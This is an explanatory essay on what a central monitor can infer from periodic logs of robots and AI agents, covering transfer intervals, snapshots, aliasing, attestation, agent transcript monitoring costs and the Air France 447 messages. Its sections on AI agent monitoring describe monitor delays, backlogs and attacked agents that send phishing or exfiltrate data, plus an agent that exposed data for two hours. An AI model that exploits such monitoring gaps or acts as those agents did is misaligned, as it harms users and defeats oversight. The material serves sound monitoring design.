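# Hourly log transfers from autonomous machines: what a central monitor can and cannot infer

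## What machines record and how the records reach a monitor

Robots, vehicles, aircraft and AI agents often work unattended. They record what they do and send some of those records to a remote operator, either continuously or at fixed times, such as once an hour. The operator has to work out from these records where a machine is, whether it is doing its job and, if something has gone wrong, what happened. Some answers come late or never, depending largely on how engineers designed the machine to record and send data.

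A *log* is a time-ordered record in which a machine, or the systems around it, writes an entry for each event. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. An occurrence that no sensor or program observes therefore gets no entry. *Telemetry* consists of the measurements and log entries that a machine sends to a receiver elsewhere. The receiver is the *central monitor*, the system and people that collect and examine records from many machines.

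A *heartbeat* is a short message sent on a schedule to show that the sender is still working and connected. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a messaging standard for drones, components on radio links usually send one heartbeat a second and treat another system as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats. The standard does not set either number because the right values depend on the link.

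A *departure* occurs when a machine leaves its permitted place, route or task without authorisation, whatever the cause. A delivery robot might turn down the wrong street, or an AI agent might enter a computer without permission. A fault, a thief or a badly worded instruction can cause a departure.

### The path of one entry

A hypothetical inspection robot patrols one building. Every second, it writes a line to a file with the time, its position and speed, the last motor command, the battery level and any fault codes. Every hour, on the hour, it closes the file, sends it to the central monitor and opens a new one. Its *recording interval*, the time between entries, is one second. Its *transfer interval*, the time between scheduled transfers, is one hour, so a full file holds 3,600 lines.

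Each log line begins as a measurement, but most measurements are never logged. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), which documents a weed-removing farm robot, lists a motion sensor that delivers 200 readings a second, wheel sensors that deliver 10 and satellite positioning that delivers 5. If the inspection robot carried the same motion sensor, its log would leave out 199 of every 200 readings, unless the software recorded an average or a maximum.

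Software also records only some details of an event. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) notes that one program may record a network address without the user's name while another records the name without the address, which makes it hard to link the two records later. The guide concerns computer security, but NIST considers its principles applicable to other logs. It remains the final version because NIST is still working through comments on the 2023 draft, according to its *Log Management* page.

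Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order. In NIST's example, the timestamps put event A 45 seconds before event B, when A actually happened two minutes after B. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, part of an open standard for telemetry, therefore provides one field for the time an event occurred and another for the time a system observed it. The second field helps an analyst notice a gap between the two times, but it cannot correct a wrong clock.

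The machine then stores the entry. When a log reaches its maximum size, the software may overwrite the oldest entries or stop recording, and NIST counts both as losses. *AgiPIX* (2026), a paper on an indoor inspection drone, warns that recordings made with ROS 2, a common robot software framework, can grow quickly, become corrupted and use up memory. The drone therefore records in segments limited by size and time.

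Closing a file can also take several minutes. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft experiment whose team first tested its recording software on the ground. With compression switched on, the software took about 10 minutes to close a 5 GB file. Small or uncompressed files closed almost at once. The team also saw a risk that the recording's database would stay in an uncommitted state, from which data are difficult to recover, so it switched compression off during recording and compressed the files later, before sending them down. Hourly transfers have the same weakness, because the file still open when a machine fails is the most exposed to damage and holds the latest events.

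Log entries can also be lost in transmission. Many computers send them with syslog, a simple logging method, and NIST found that most versions of it relied on UDP, a network protocol that doesn't guarantee that entries will arrive or stay in order. The alternative, TCP, is designed to ensure delivery but needs more bandwidth and usually more time. Where a connection is intermittent, an operator can place a server near the machines to store entries and forward them when the connection returns.

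Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for telemetry from its coding agent Claude Code, describes an optional script that supplies login details for each export. If the script fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again.

At the *collector*, the server that takes in entries from many machines, software may discard entries as uninteresting or merge a thousand similar ones into a single entry with a count. It may also cap how many messages it accepts from one source. NIST points out that a machine in serious trouble may produce an unusual number of messages, and a collector with a cap then drops some of them. Filtering at the collector normally leaves the original file on the machine intact, so an operator can retrieve the missing entries if the machine is still there.

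An automatic check then compares the entries with rules or looks for patterns across several sources. A check finds only what its author thought to describe. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of AI agents for refusals to carry out a task, using keywords such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of the keywords.

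The last step is for a person to read the entries, and an entry that survives every earlier step can still go unread and have no effect. NIST reported in 2006 that administrators tended to treat log analysis as boring and low in priority, often had no training in it, and turned to the logs only after some other sign of trouble. The volume of logs has grown in the twenty years since. Dubois and colleagues regard reading every transcript in a large collection as impractical and recommend sampling, with extra weight on rare but important cases. People will therefore never look at many of the entries unless a program or an incident gives them a reason to.

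### Stream, batch and snapshot

"Hourly logging" can mean three things. The machine may send entries continuously, with somebody reviewing them every hour. It may send everything recorded since the last transfer at once, which is a *batch transfer*. Or it may report only its condition at one moment each hour, which is a *snapshot*. For the inspection robot, the first arrangement delivers each line within a few seconds, the second delivers 3,600 lines together, and the third delivers one line and omits the other 3,599.

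Streams, batches and snapshots suit different purposes. Intervening while an event is still going on requires a stream, but the stream can carry just a few key values, because that is all a person about to press a stop button needs. Diagnosis can wait for a batch but requires detailed data. Accountability, meaning the ability to show afterwards what the machine did and under whose authority, requires a record that covers the whole period and that the operator has kept safe. A batch can provide such a record. Snapshots need few resources and are good enough for tracking battery levels across a fleet, but as evidence of conduct they cover only single moments.

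An operator can combine live streaming with recording for later study. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a driverless race car that streams critical data to a base station, including its distance from the planned line, its steering and its speed. Staff there can trigger a safe stop if any value leaves its acceptable range. The car's software records much more for later study, including processor load, memory use, running programs and traffic on the vehicle's internal network. In the final run, the driving data came to 3.7 GB, excluding data from the cameras and other perception sensors.

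Software agents usually have a better connection than a race car, and their telemetry can be close to continuous. Once an administrator turns telemetry on, Claude Code exports events every 5 seconds and numerical measurements every 60 seconds by default, according to Anthropic. Operators therefore often choose an hourly interval to save money, limit bandwidth or protect privacy, rather than because the technology requires it. Scarfone and Souppaya let each organisation decide how often to transfer logs, how much space to reserve at the source and how to handle transfer errors. They add that recording more is not necessarily better.

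### What the entries contain

A robot's log consists mostly of numbers from sensors and controllers, while an AI agent's log consists mostly of text. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, reasons, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and continues until it stops. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's log into inputs, the execution loop and outputs, and notes that a loop may run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The log of one run is called a *transcript*. The text the model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers, is called its *chain of thought*.

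| | Robot or vehicle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Sensor readings, position fixes, operator's commands | Instructions, user messages, retrieved documents |
| Traces of internal activity | Estimated position, planned path, processor load | Chain of thought, where the log includes it |
| What the machine does | Steering, throttle and motor commands | Tool calls: searches, commands, file edits |
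| What comes back | Measured speed, distance from planned path, fault codes | Tool results, error messages |
| Set-up and metadata | Times, software versions, hardware status | Times, model name, token counts, available tools |

(A token is the unit, often a piece of a word, in which language models process text.)

Agent logs differ enormously in how much they record. The research tool TRACE, described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), keeps one of the fuller logs. It records the agent's standing instructions, the complete context before each call to the model, each tool call, and every change to the agent's memory or workspace files. It also records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reports, since the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model. A researcher can therefore see what context the agent had at each step. This can be hard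 to reconstruct without such a record because, as Kirgis and colleagues explain, parts of the context come from the task, the software around the model and the model's provider.

Commercial systems record much less by default, to protect privacy and limit the volume of data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a proposed common format for records of AI calls, lists token counts, the model's name and error types as standard fields. Messages, standing instructions and tool definitions are optional and are recorded only if someone turns them on.

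Claude Code's exported telemetry follows the same pattern. By default it omits the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls. An administrator can include them, but the response events still leave out the model's thinking, and the software cuts response text at 60 KB. Anthropic also notes that the records do not name the machine on which a session ran unless someone adds the name, so a monitor may be unable to tell from them where an agent has been. Logging an agent can therefore mean keeping either a nearly complete transcript or a list of times, tool names and sizes.

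Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found the same unevenness in research systems. Logs commonly include inputs, results and runtime data, but less often include reasoning or permissions (what the agent was allowed to do). Missing permissions matter a lot for identifying departures, because an auditor may see the exact command an agent used to open a file and still be unable to tell whether the agent was allowed to open it.

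The survey also distinguishes two places to record from. Most systems record from inside the agent's own software, which gives rich context but covers only what that software exposes. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools or the operating system underneath. Those records can cover activity that the agent's software does not report, but they contain less information about which step or purpose an action belonged to. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two. Robots have a similar outside record whenever a door controller or camera registers them passing.

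### The inspection robot at 15:00

On the day in question the invented robot leaves its building at 14:20, and the file due at 15:00 never arrives. It sends nothing between files. At 15:00 the newest line at the central monitor therefore dates from 13:59:59, when the robot was still inside. The missing file should have held 3,600 lines: 1,200 from before the departure and 2,400 from after it. The operator does not yet know that there was a departure, and has a complete record up to 14:00 and then nothing. The questions from that point on are these:

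- Has the robot failed, has the connection failed, or has something else stopped the transfer?
- Where is the robot now, and is it still moving?
- Did it leave the building, and if so when and by what route?
- Did the same cause produce both the departure and the missing file?
- What did it do between 14:00 and 15:00, and did it harm anyone or anything?
- Did a fault, an instruction or a person make it leave, and could its log settle that even in principle?
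- Did the earlier files contain a warning that the automatic checks or the staff missed?
- Does the 14:00–15:00 file still exist on the robot, and if it turns up, has anyone altered it?
- Did any other system, such as a door controller, record the robot?
- Should the operator stop the other robots of the same type, and when?
- Whom does the law oblige the operator to tell, and which records must it keep?

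## What an hourly interval delays and what it misses

The inspection robot left its building at 14:20, but the operator is not due to hear of it until the 15:00 transfer. Delays this long are normal with hourly batches, but the log lines usually arrive eventually. If the robot sent hourly snapshots instead, the operator would never receive most of those lines.

### From the event to someone who can act

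With hourly transfers, the record of an event waits up to an hour to be sent, depending on how long ago the last transfer left. If the event is equally likely to happen at any minute, the average wait is 30 minutes, and the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes is one in four. These figures don't apply to events that recur at a fixed time. For example, if transfers leave on the hour, the record of a fault that occurs at five past every hour always waits 55 minutes.

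The age of information, which is how old the receiver's newest data are at any moment, gives the same figure. Plotted over time, this age forms a sawtooth, and *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) calculates its average by dividing the area under the curve by the time. With hourly transfers and an instant upload, the age climbs from 0 to 60 minutes and drops back to 0. Each tooth is a triangle with an area of ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800, and dividing by 60 gives an average age of 30 minutes. The age is also the length of log not yet transferred, so a robot destroyed with its log at a random moment loses, on average, the last 30 minutes of its record.

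The wait for the transfer is only part of the detection delay:

detection delay = wait for transfer + upload + processing + queue + decision

Suppose the robot's file takes 1 minute to upload and the automatic check takes 2. The alert then waits in a queue for 20 minutes, which is within a control room's 30-minute target for opening alerts, and the person who opens it needs 7 minutes to understand it. These steps add 30 minutes to the wait for the next hourly transfer, so the full delay is 60 minutes on average and 90 at worst. Transferring every 5 minutes would cut the average to 32.5 minutes, but transferring every minute would save only 2 more. The queue and the reader would then account for 27 of the remaining 30.5 minutes, so a second person on the shift would help more than a faster connection.

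Long delays also occur at companies with plenty of bandwidth. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an AI agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Waiting for an hourly transfer could explain at most one of those hours.

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the harm is completed. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, many of them under attack. In the harmful ones, they marked the window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the harm, and counted an alert as timely only if it fell inside that window. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and mails out the stolen data at message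 68. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages where a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and 2 where a malicious instruction had come in through a tool's output.

Agents get through that many messages in seconds or minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) timed a coding agent running on a small, fast model and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, over a modest sample of 65 intervals. At that pace, an hourly batch holds about 2,350 actions. Larger models are slower, but even one action every 30 seconds would produce 120 per batch. A monitor that receives logs hourly can therefore detect harm of this kind only after it has happened.

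### What a snapshot catches

A machine that reports its condition every *T* minutes can miss an event that lasts *d* minutes if *d* is shorter than *T*. A snapshot records the event only if the event begins within the *d* minutes before the snapshot, so an event at a random time has a *d*/*T* chance of being recorded. For a 5-minute excursion and an hourly snapshot, that chance is 5/60, or 1 in 12. An event that lasts at least as long as the interval is always recorded.

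| | Every 60 min | Every 15 min | Every 5 min | Every 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a snapshot catches a 30-second event | 1 in 120 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| … a 5-minute event | 1 in 12 | 1 in 3 | certain | certain |
| … a 30-minute event | 1 in 2 | certain | certain | certain |
| Average wait, if the transfer is a batch | 30 min | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | 30 s |
| Transfers per day | 24 | 96 | 288 | 1,440 |

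Hourly snapshots are more likely to catch a robot that makes repeated excursions, but the chance rises slowly. The chance of missing one 5-minute excursion is 11/12, and the chance of missing ten independent ones is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 0.42. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is therefore about 58%, and it takes 35 excursions to reach 95%. These figures depend on the excursions being independent. If the robot leaves at 20 past every hour and returns at 25 past, snapshots on the hour will miss it every time.

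A snapshot that catches an event is also hard to interpret. If one snapshot shows the robot outside and those before and after show it inside, it may have been out for a few seconds or for nearly two hours. A long series of snapshots does give a good estimate of the share of time a machine spends in some condition. If 3% of a year's snapshots show the robot outside, it probably spent about 3% of the year there, provided that the timing of its trips is unrelated to the snapshot schedule. But twelve 5-minute trips and one hour-long trip produce the same expected number of sightings, and an operator may care a great deal which happened.

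### A 61-minute cycle that looks like 61 hours

Regular snapshots can also produce a pattern that the machine never followed. Suppose the robot returns to its charger every 61 minutes and stays for 10, and one hourly snapshot is taken just as it docks. The next is taken at minute 60 of the cycle, a minute before the robot docks again. Each later snapshot falls one minute earlier in the cycle, and the sequence repeats after 61 snapshots. The operator's chart therefore shows the robot working for 51 hours and then charging for 10.

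Engineers call this *aliasing*. The apparent frequency is the difference between the sampling frequency and the true one: 1/60 − 1/61 = 1/3,660 per minute. A 61-minute cycle therefore appears to take 3,660 minutes, or 61 hours. If the cycle took exactly 60 minutes, the robot would appear not to cycle, because every snapshot would show it at the same point.

To follow a cycle, a monitor needs more than two samples per repetition, which here means a snapshot at least every 30 minutes. Snapshots at irregular times also break up the false pattern.

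Batches can have the same error, because every line in the file is a sample. The inspection robot writes one line a second, so if its frame vibrated 10.1 times a second, the file would show a slow sway that repeats every ten seconds. The robot could prevent this by recording more often or by smoothing out the fast vibration before recording, but not by sending the file more often.

### Averages, maxima and counters

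A machine can also report an average over the whole hour. This uses every measurement, so it doesn't depend on when a single reading is taken, but it dilutes anything brief. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second all hour, apart from 10 seconds when it runs down a ramp at 3 metres a second, its average speed is 0.507 metres a second, which is too close to its usual speed for anyone to notice.

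Network engineers know this problem from microbursts, which are traffic spikes lasting tens to hundreds of microseconds. Ihle, Zink and Menth (2026), in *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG*, generated such bursts to test network equipment. The bursts overloaded receivers and switches, but conventional traffic-rate monitoring could barely detect them. Such monitoring works at intervals of about a second, and a 500-microsecond burst would fill only 1/2000 of a second. The measured rate therefore stays low, and only the count of lost packets reveals the overload.

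Similar figures would recover some of the lost information about the robot. The hour's maximum speed, 3 metres a second, would add only one number to the report, but it would not show when the robot reached that speed or for how long. A counter of seconds spent above 1 metre a second would add the duration, 10 seconds. Running totals also help when a report is lost, because the difference between the 14:00 and 16:00 readings covers both hours even if the 15:00 reading never arrived. However, a restart may reset the total to zero, and a counter covers only what its designer chose to count.

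An event-triggered message reduces both the delay and the loss. The robot sends a line as soon as its position crosses the edge of the building, without waiting for the hourly transfer. Some small embedded devices already send their logs this way. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes designs that interrupt a running program to send its log when storage fills up, a timer runs out or the program ends. The interruptions leave the device less time for its work, especially when a long program needs several.

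### Measuring often and collecting seldom

In a snapshot scheme, a machine measures as often as it reports. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates the two in a defence for unattended devices, such as cheap connected sensors. The usual way to look for malware on such a device is *remote attestation*, in which a trusted computer, the verifier, requests a cryptographic fingerprint of the device's memory and compares it with the expected one. The fingerprint covers only the moment of the request, so it does not reveal malware that left the device earlier. This is the same *d*/*T* problem, where *d* is the length of the infection.

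Under ERASMUS, the device takes its own fingerprint on a timer. It stores each result with the time and a code that only the protected measuring routine can produce, so the verifier will notice any tampering. The verifier collects the stored results later. The measurement interval, *T_M*, determines which short infections leave a trace, and the collection interval, *T_C*, determines how long the verifier takes to find out about them.

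With measurements every 5 minutes and a collection every hour, each collection returns *T_C*/*T_M* = 12 results. An infection that lasts 5 minutes or more is present during at least one measurement, and the result reaches the verifier after about 30 minutes on average. At collection, the newest result is on average 2.5 minutes old, half the measurement interval. The device stores its results in a fixed block of memory and overwrites the oldest, so if the block holds *n* results, the verifier must collect at least every *n* × *T_M* minutes to avoid losing any. With room for 24 results, the verifier can miss one hourly collection without losing data.

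Separating measurement from collection is useful because measuring memory takes the device much longer than sending the results. On a board with a 1 GHz processor, fingerprinting 10 MB of memory took 285.6 milliseconds. A collection took 0.015 milliseconds, because the device only had to read out stored results and send them. A weaker 8 MHz device with 10 KB of memory needed about 7 seconds for a measurement and could do nothing else during that time. One measurement an hour takes up 0.2% of such a device's time, one every 5 minutes takes 2.3%, and one every minute takes 12%.

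Carpent and colleagues suggest letting a device that is busy with an urgent task postpone a measurement within a set window, and having a group of devices take turns so that only a few are measuring at once. They also suggest irregular intervals, within fixed limits, so that malware cannot predict the next measurement.

Some gap always remains between measurements. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, argue that measuring ever more often to close it could leave the device too little time for its real work. They propose a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and keeps that record where the device's software can't alter it. The next report then reveals the change even if the malware has erased itself. The device also doesn't have to fingerprint its whole memory again when nothing has changed.

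The inspection robot records its sensor readings about once a second and transfers the log once an hour. Anything its sensors register for more than about a second therefore ends up in the log, and the hourly transfer affects only when the operator can read it.

### The price of a shorter interval

Much of the argument for making every interval as short as possible is right. Halving the interval halves the average wait, doubles the chance that a snapshot catches a short event, and halves the amount of record lost along with a machine. The argument also holds that more data cannot leave an operator knowing less, that anyone who finds the extra data useless can ignore them, and that hourly intervals are left over from a time when connections were bad.

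The argument goes wrong at "ignore". Data that nobody reads bring no earlier warning, and reading them can be the largest cost of all.

Bandwidth and energy are often the smaller problem. If the robot logs one 100-byte line per second, an hour of logs takes 360 KB, whether the robot sends it in one file or sixty. A shorter interval adds only the overhead of each transfer, such as waking the radio and setting up a connection. This overhead matters for a sensor that must run for years on one battery, but hardly at all for a robot that recharges every day. If the robot sends snapshots instead, the volume of data also grows in proportion to the frequency of transfers.

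Storage depends on what the entries contain and how many machines send them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) presents a logger that writes a record whenever information moves within an AI agent's software, for example into its memory or out to a tool. A record averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on its type. A run that produces a thousand records therefore needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need half a terabyte. Agents that work through a graphical screen need much more storage, because archived screenshots for a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

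Very large operators cannot keep everything. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines *traces*, the records that follow a single request through the many programs that handle it. One e-commerce system at Alibaba produced 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). The five services with the most traces averaged 7,639 GB a day, which would cost about $115,000 a month to store in full. Alibaba therefore kept only a sample, and the system had discarded 27% of the traces that analysts looked up over 30 days.

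Random sampling is especially bad at preserving rare events. In a test system that *Gleaner* (2026) describes, a quarter of the possible paths through the software accounted for 82% of the traces, so a random sample would contain mostly routine traces. Huang and colleagues instead keep the basic pattern of every trace and the full details of only some. This cut storage to 2.7% of its former volume and network traffic to 4.2%. Sending the robot's maximum speed along with its snapshot follows the same idea of keeping a little information about everything.

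AI agents differ most from robots in how their logs are reviewed, because a useful check of a transcript usually takes another language model. Having a model read each run once, after it has ended, is cheap. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates a cost of about $18,600 for a model to grade 258,134 runs of about 28,000 tokens each, or 7 cents a run. Looking for patterns across many runs takes more work, because together they routinely exceed what one model can read at once. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) therefore had some models propose patterns from a small sample and others test each pattern against every run.

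Checking every action as it happens can lengthen the delay it is meant to shorten, because actions queue up when the monitor is slower than the agent. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that reasons about each action in turn. In the most favourable case, it needed 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. For agents built as a mixture of experts, a design that saves computation by using only part of the model for each token, it needed 41 to 64 times as much. One check took 33 seconds, while the agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn, so a monitor that handles one check at a time would fall behind. In an hour, the fastest of these agents takes about 620 turns and the monitor checks 109, leaving a backlog that would take more than four and a half hours to clear. Handling 24 checks together reduces the computing time to 3.2 seconds each, which is fast enough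 to keep pace, but each verdict still takes half a minute or longer to arrive.

The amount of reading grows even faster if the monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning at every check, as one of the designs that Pramod and colleagues tested does. For a transcript of 100 messages, a check after every message means reading 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. A check after every tenth message means reading 550. Doubling the length of the transcript roughly quadruples the reading in both cases.

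The extra checks are more useful when the work is going badly than when it is going well, where they mostly just use more tokens. In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first attempted 300 programming tasks alone and solved 145. It then ran again with a stronger model that looked at its progress every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave advice. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it now solved 37 with a check every 3 steps and 22 with a check every 15. On the 145 it had solved alone, its success rate stayed at 88% or above at every interval. Checking every 15 steps instead of every 3 saved about a third of the tokens. Part of the gain surely comes from the stronger model's advice, so these figures don't measure detection alone.

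An operator doesn't know in advance which runs will have problems, so the team made the interval between checks adjust automatically. It grows after each check that finds at most minor problems and returns to its starting value after a check that finds a serious one. With this scheme, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone.

Another option is to check often using little computation. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for its real-time misuse filters from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what the light check flags. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes a method that shortens each transcript and marks likely failures in it before a single model reads it, which made evaluation about six times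 cheaper than with an earlier tool. The system in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) goes furthest, making no model calls while a machine-learning experiment trains for hours. Instead, simple software checks every 15 minutes that the process is still running and reads the last 50 lines of its log. The system calls a language model only when the process ends, so the model would not examine an experiment running on the wrong data until it finished.

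Short intervals are therefore easiest to justify for recording, which is usually cheap and cannot be done later, and hardest to justify for expensive review. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies set the level of monitoring by risk, with close attention to an agent that checks loan applications and much less to one that summarises meetings.

### The robot that left at 14:20

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre a second over open ground. The file due at 15:00 doesn't arrive, and an automatic check flags this at once. With the same 20 minutes in the queue and 7 minutes of thought as before, someone realises at 15:27 that the robot may be missing. By then, 67 minutes after crossing the boundary, it could be 4 km away, anywhere in an area of about 50 square kilometres. If the robot had sent a message when it crossed the boundary, someone would have realised this at 14:47, with the robot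 at most 1.6 km away and about 8 square kilometres to search. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so the last half hour of waiting adds the most to it.

Suppose instead that the robot had come back at 14:50 and its transfers had worked. The hourly file would contain 1,800 lines about the excursion, but an hourly snapshot would show the robot in its building at both 14:00 and 15:00, so the operator would have no reason to ask whether it had left. The snapshot would have revealed the excursion if it had also included the robot's greatest distance from the charger during the past hour.

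The operator would therefore gain little from sending the whole file every minute, and would do better to keep the one-second recording and the hourly file and add a heartbeat every minute and a boundary message. At 50 bytes each, the heartbeats come to 72 KB a day, less than 1% of the files' 8.6 MB. The boundary message depends on the robot's estimate of its position, so a robot that left while its estimate still placed it indoors would not send one. If the fault that stopped the 15:00 file had already cut the connection at 14:20, the message would not have arrived either, but the operator could have told from the missing heartbeats when contact was lost, to within a minute or two.

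## What logs reveal about activity inside the machine

The inspection robot's log contains only what a sensor measured or a program wrote down. The robot also has *internal activity*, meaning its computation, reasoning and stored state. It keeps a map, plans a route and holds a destination in memory, but none of these appear in its log. An operator can sometimes work out hidden quantities from logged ones, and control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines, shows when this is possible.

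### Working out a hidden quantity

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea of *observability* around 1960. A system is observable if someone who watches only its outputs for a finite time can work out its complete internal state. The state is the set of numbers that determines what the system does next, apart from any outside influence. The definition assumes that the observer knows the rules by which the state changes.

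For the simplest systems, two equations describe everything:

x(k+1) = A·x(k)  and  y(k) = C·x(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, and the matrix A turns it into the next state. The reading y(k) is what the sensor delivers, and C describes which parts of the state the sensor measures. The reading at the start is C·x(0), and the one after it is CA·x(0). If the state consists of two numbers, two readings are enough to find both, provided that they give two independent equations. The rank test checks this. It stacks the rows C and CA on top of each other and counts how many are independent. A rank of 2 means that the system is observable. (For a state of *n* numbers, the stack runs from C to CAⁿ⁻¹ and needs rank *n*.)

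Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor at constant speed, and its only sensor measures position. The state is its position and speed, and each step lasts one second:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],  C = [1, 0],  CA = [1, 1]

The rows [1, 0] and [1, 1] are independent, so the matrix they form has rank 2. If the readings are 5 metres and then, one second later, 7 metres, the robot is moving at 2 metres a second. The monitor can work out the speed from the log even though the robot has no speed sensor.

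Now suppose the robot is parked and its motor is cooling down. The state is its position and the number of degrees by which the motor is warmer than the room, which halves every minute. The sensor still measures only position:

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]],  C = [1, 0],  CA = [1, 0]

The matrix has the same row twice, so its rank is 1. A robot parked at 5 metres produces the readings 5, 5, 5 whether its motor is cold or 80 degrees warmer than the room. Reading the sensor every millisecond, or transferring the log every second, would only produce more fives, because the temperature never affects the position. A thermometer would distinguish the two cases with one reading, adding the row [0, 1] to the matrix and raising its rank to 2.

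Even without a thermometer, the operator can infer that the motor has cooled. If its excess temperature halves every minute, then after ten minutes it is less than a thousandth of what it was. Control engineers call such a system *detectable* because the hidden part of its state decays on its own. But the operator infers this from the assumed cooling rule, not from the log, and the inference is wrong if a fault keeps heating the motor.

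The rank test also doesn't show how accurate an answer will be. If each position reading can be wrong by 1 centimetre, two readings a second apart give the rolling robot's speed to within 2 centimetres a second, but two readings a tenth of a second apart give it only to within 20 centimetres a second.

Operators rarely need to know the whole state. They may only want to know whether the robot is in the building, and they can infer that from the log even if they can't infer anything about the motor. Engineers call this weaker property, where the log is enough to determine the quantities of interest but not necessarily the whole state, *functional observability*.

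Even if the operator recovers the missing file, with its positions, motor commands and fault codes, it might not show why the robot left at 14:20. A damaged map that puts the charger on the wrong side of the door could produce exactly the same entries as a new destination that somebody sent. The damaged map need not trigger a fault code, since the robot would be following it correctly. More entries of these kinds would not distinguish the two causes, but recording the map version and the source of the current destination would.

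### Air France 447: 24 messages and then the full record

Investigators of real accidents seldom have such tidy equations, and they usually never learn how good their conclusions from partial telemetry were. Air France flight 447 is an exception because investigators later found the full record.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. For almost two years, the only data investigators had from its last minutes were one position report and 24 automatic maintenance messages, which the aircraft had sent by satellite between 2:10 and 2:15 UTC.

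An onboard computer produced the maintenance messages to help mechanics with repairs. BEA's first interim report (2009), from the French air accident investigation authority, lists their weaknesses as evidence. The computer sent each message once, when a fault first appeared, and sent nothing when the fault cleared. It dated the messages only to the minute, and their order did not always match the order of events. It did not record stall warnings at all. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.)

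The thirteenth message to arrive was the most informative, showing that the flight-control computers had registered a drop in airspeed of more than 30 knots within one second. Aircraft measure airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow, and the A330 has three. BEA concluded that the speed measurements had become inconsistent, which could explain why the autopilot and automatic thrust had switched off and the flight controls had lost some of their protections. By December 2009, investigators could link 21 of the 24 messages to problems with measuring airspeed.

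Search teams found the wreck in April 2011 and raised both flight recorders in early May. One held about 1,300 kinds of measurement, and the other held two hours of cockpit sound. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) then checked the earlier analysis of the messages against the recordings.

| Question | Answer from the messages | Answer from the recorders |
|---|---|---|
| Did the speed measurements disagree? | Yes, from 2:10 | Yes, from about 2:10:04 |
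| Had the pilots selected a particular display mode? | Yes (wrong) | No, never |
| When did the flight end? | Between 2:14:26 and 2:15:14, if the crash explains the silence | 2:14:28 |
| How long did the first loss of speed readings last? | Unknown | 29 seconds on the left display, 54 on the standby instrument |
| Did the aircraft stall? | Unknown | Yes, and it remained stalled until impact |
| What did the pilots do? | Unknown | They mostly pulled the nose up |
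| What speed did the right-hand display show? | Unknown | Known only in part |

The correct answers came from reasoning about how the aircraft's systems work. For example, a message that arrived at 2:14:14 should have led to another within a minute. The second message never came, which was consistent with the flight having ended before it could be sent.

The investigators reached the wrong answer by the same kind of reasoning. One message reported that a flight path symbol had disappeared from the pilots' displays. The computer sent this message in any display mode, but the investigators believed it did so only in a certain mode, so they inferred that the pilots had selected that mode. In the rank test, this error corresponds to applying the wrong matrix to a correct reading.

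A monitor could not have told from the first minute's messages whether flight 447 would recover or stall. BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or the similar A340 had temporarily lost reliable speed readings. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost protections on all 13, and the automatic thrust disconnected on 10. These are the same faults that the messages from flight 447 reported for 2:10, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits.

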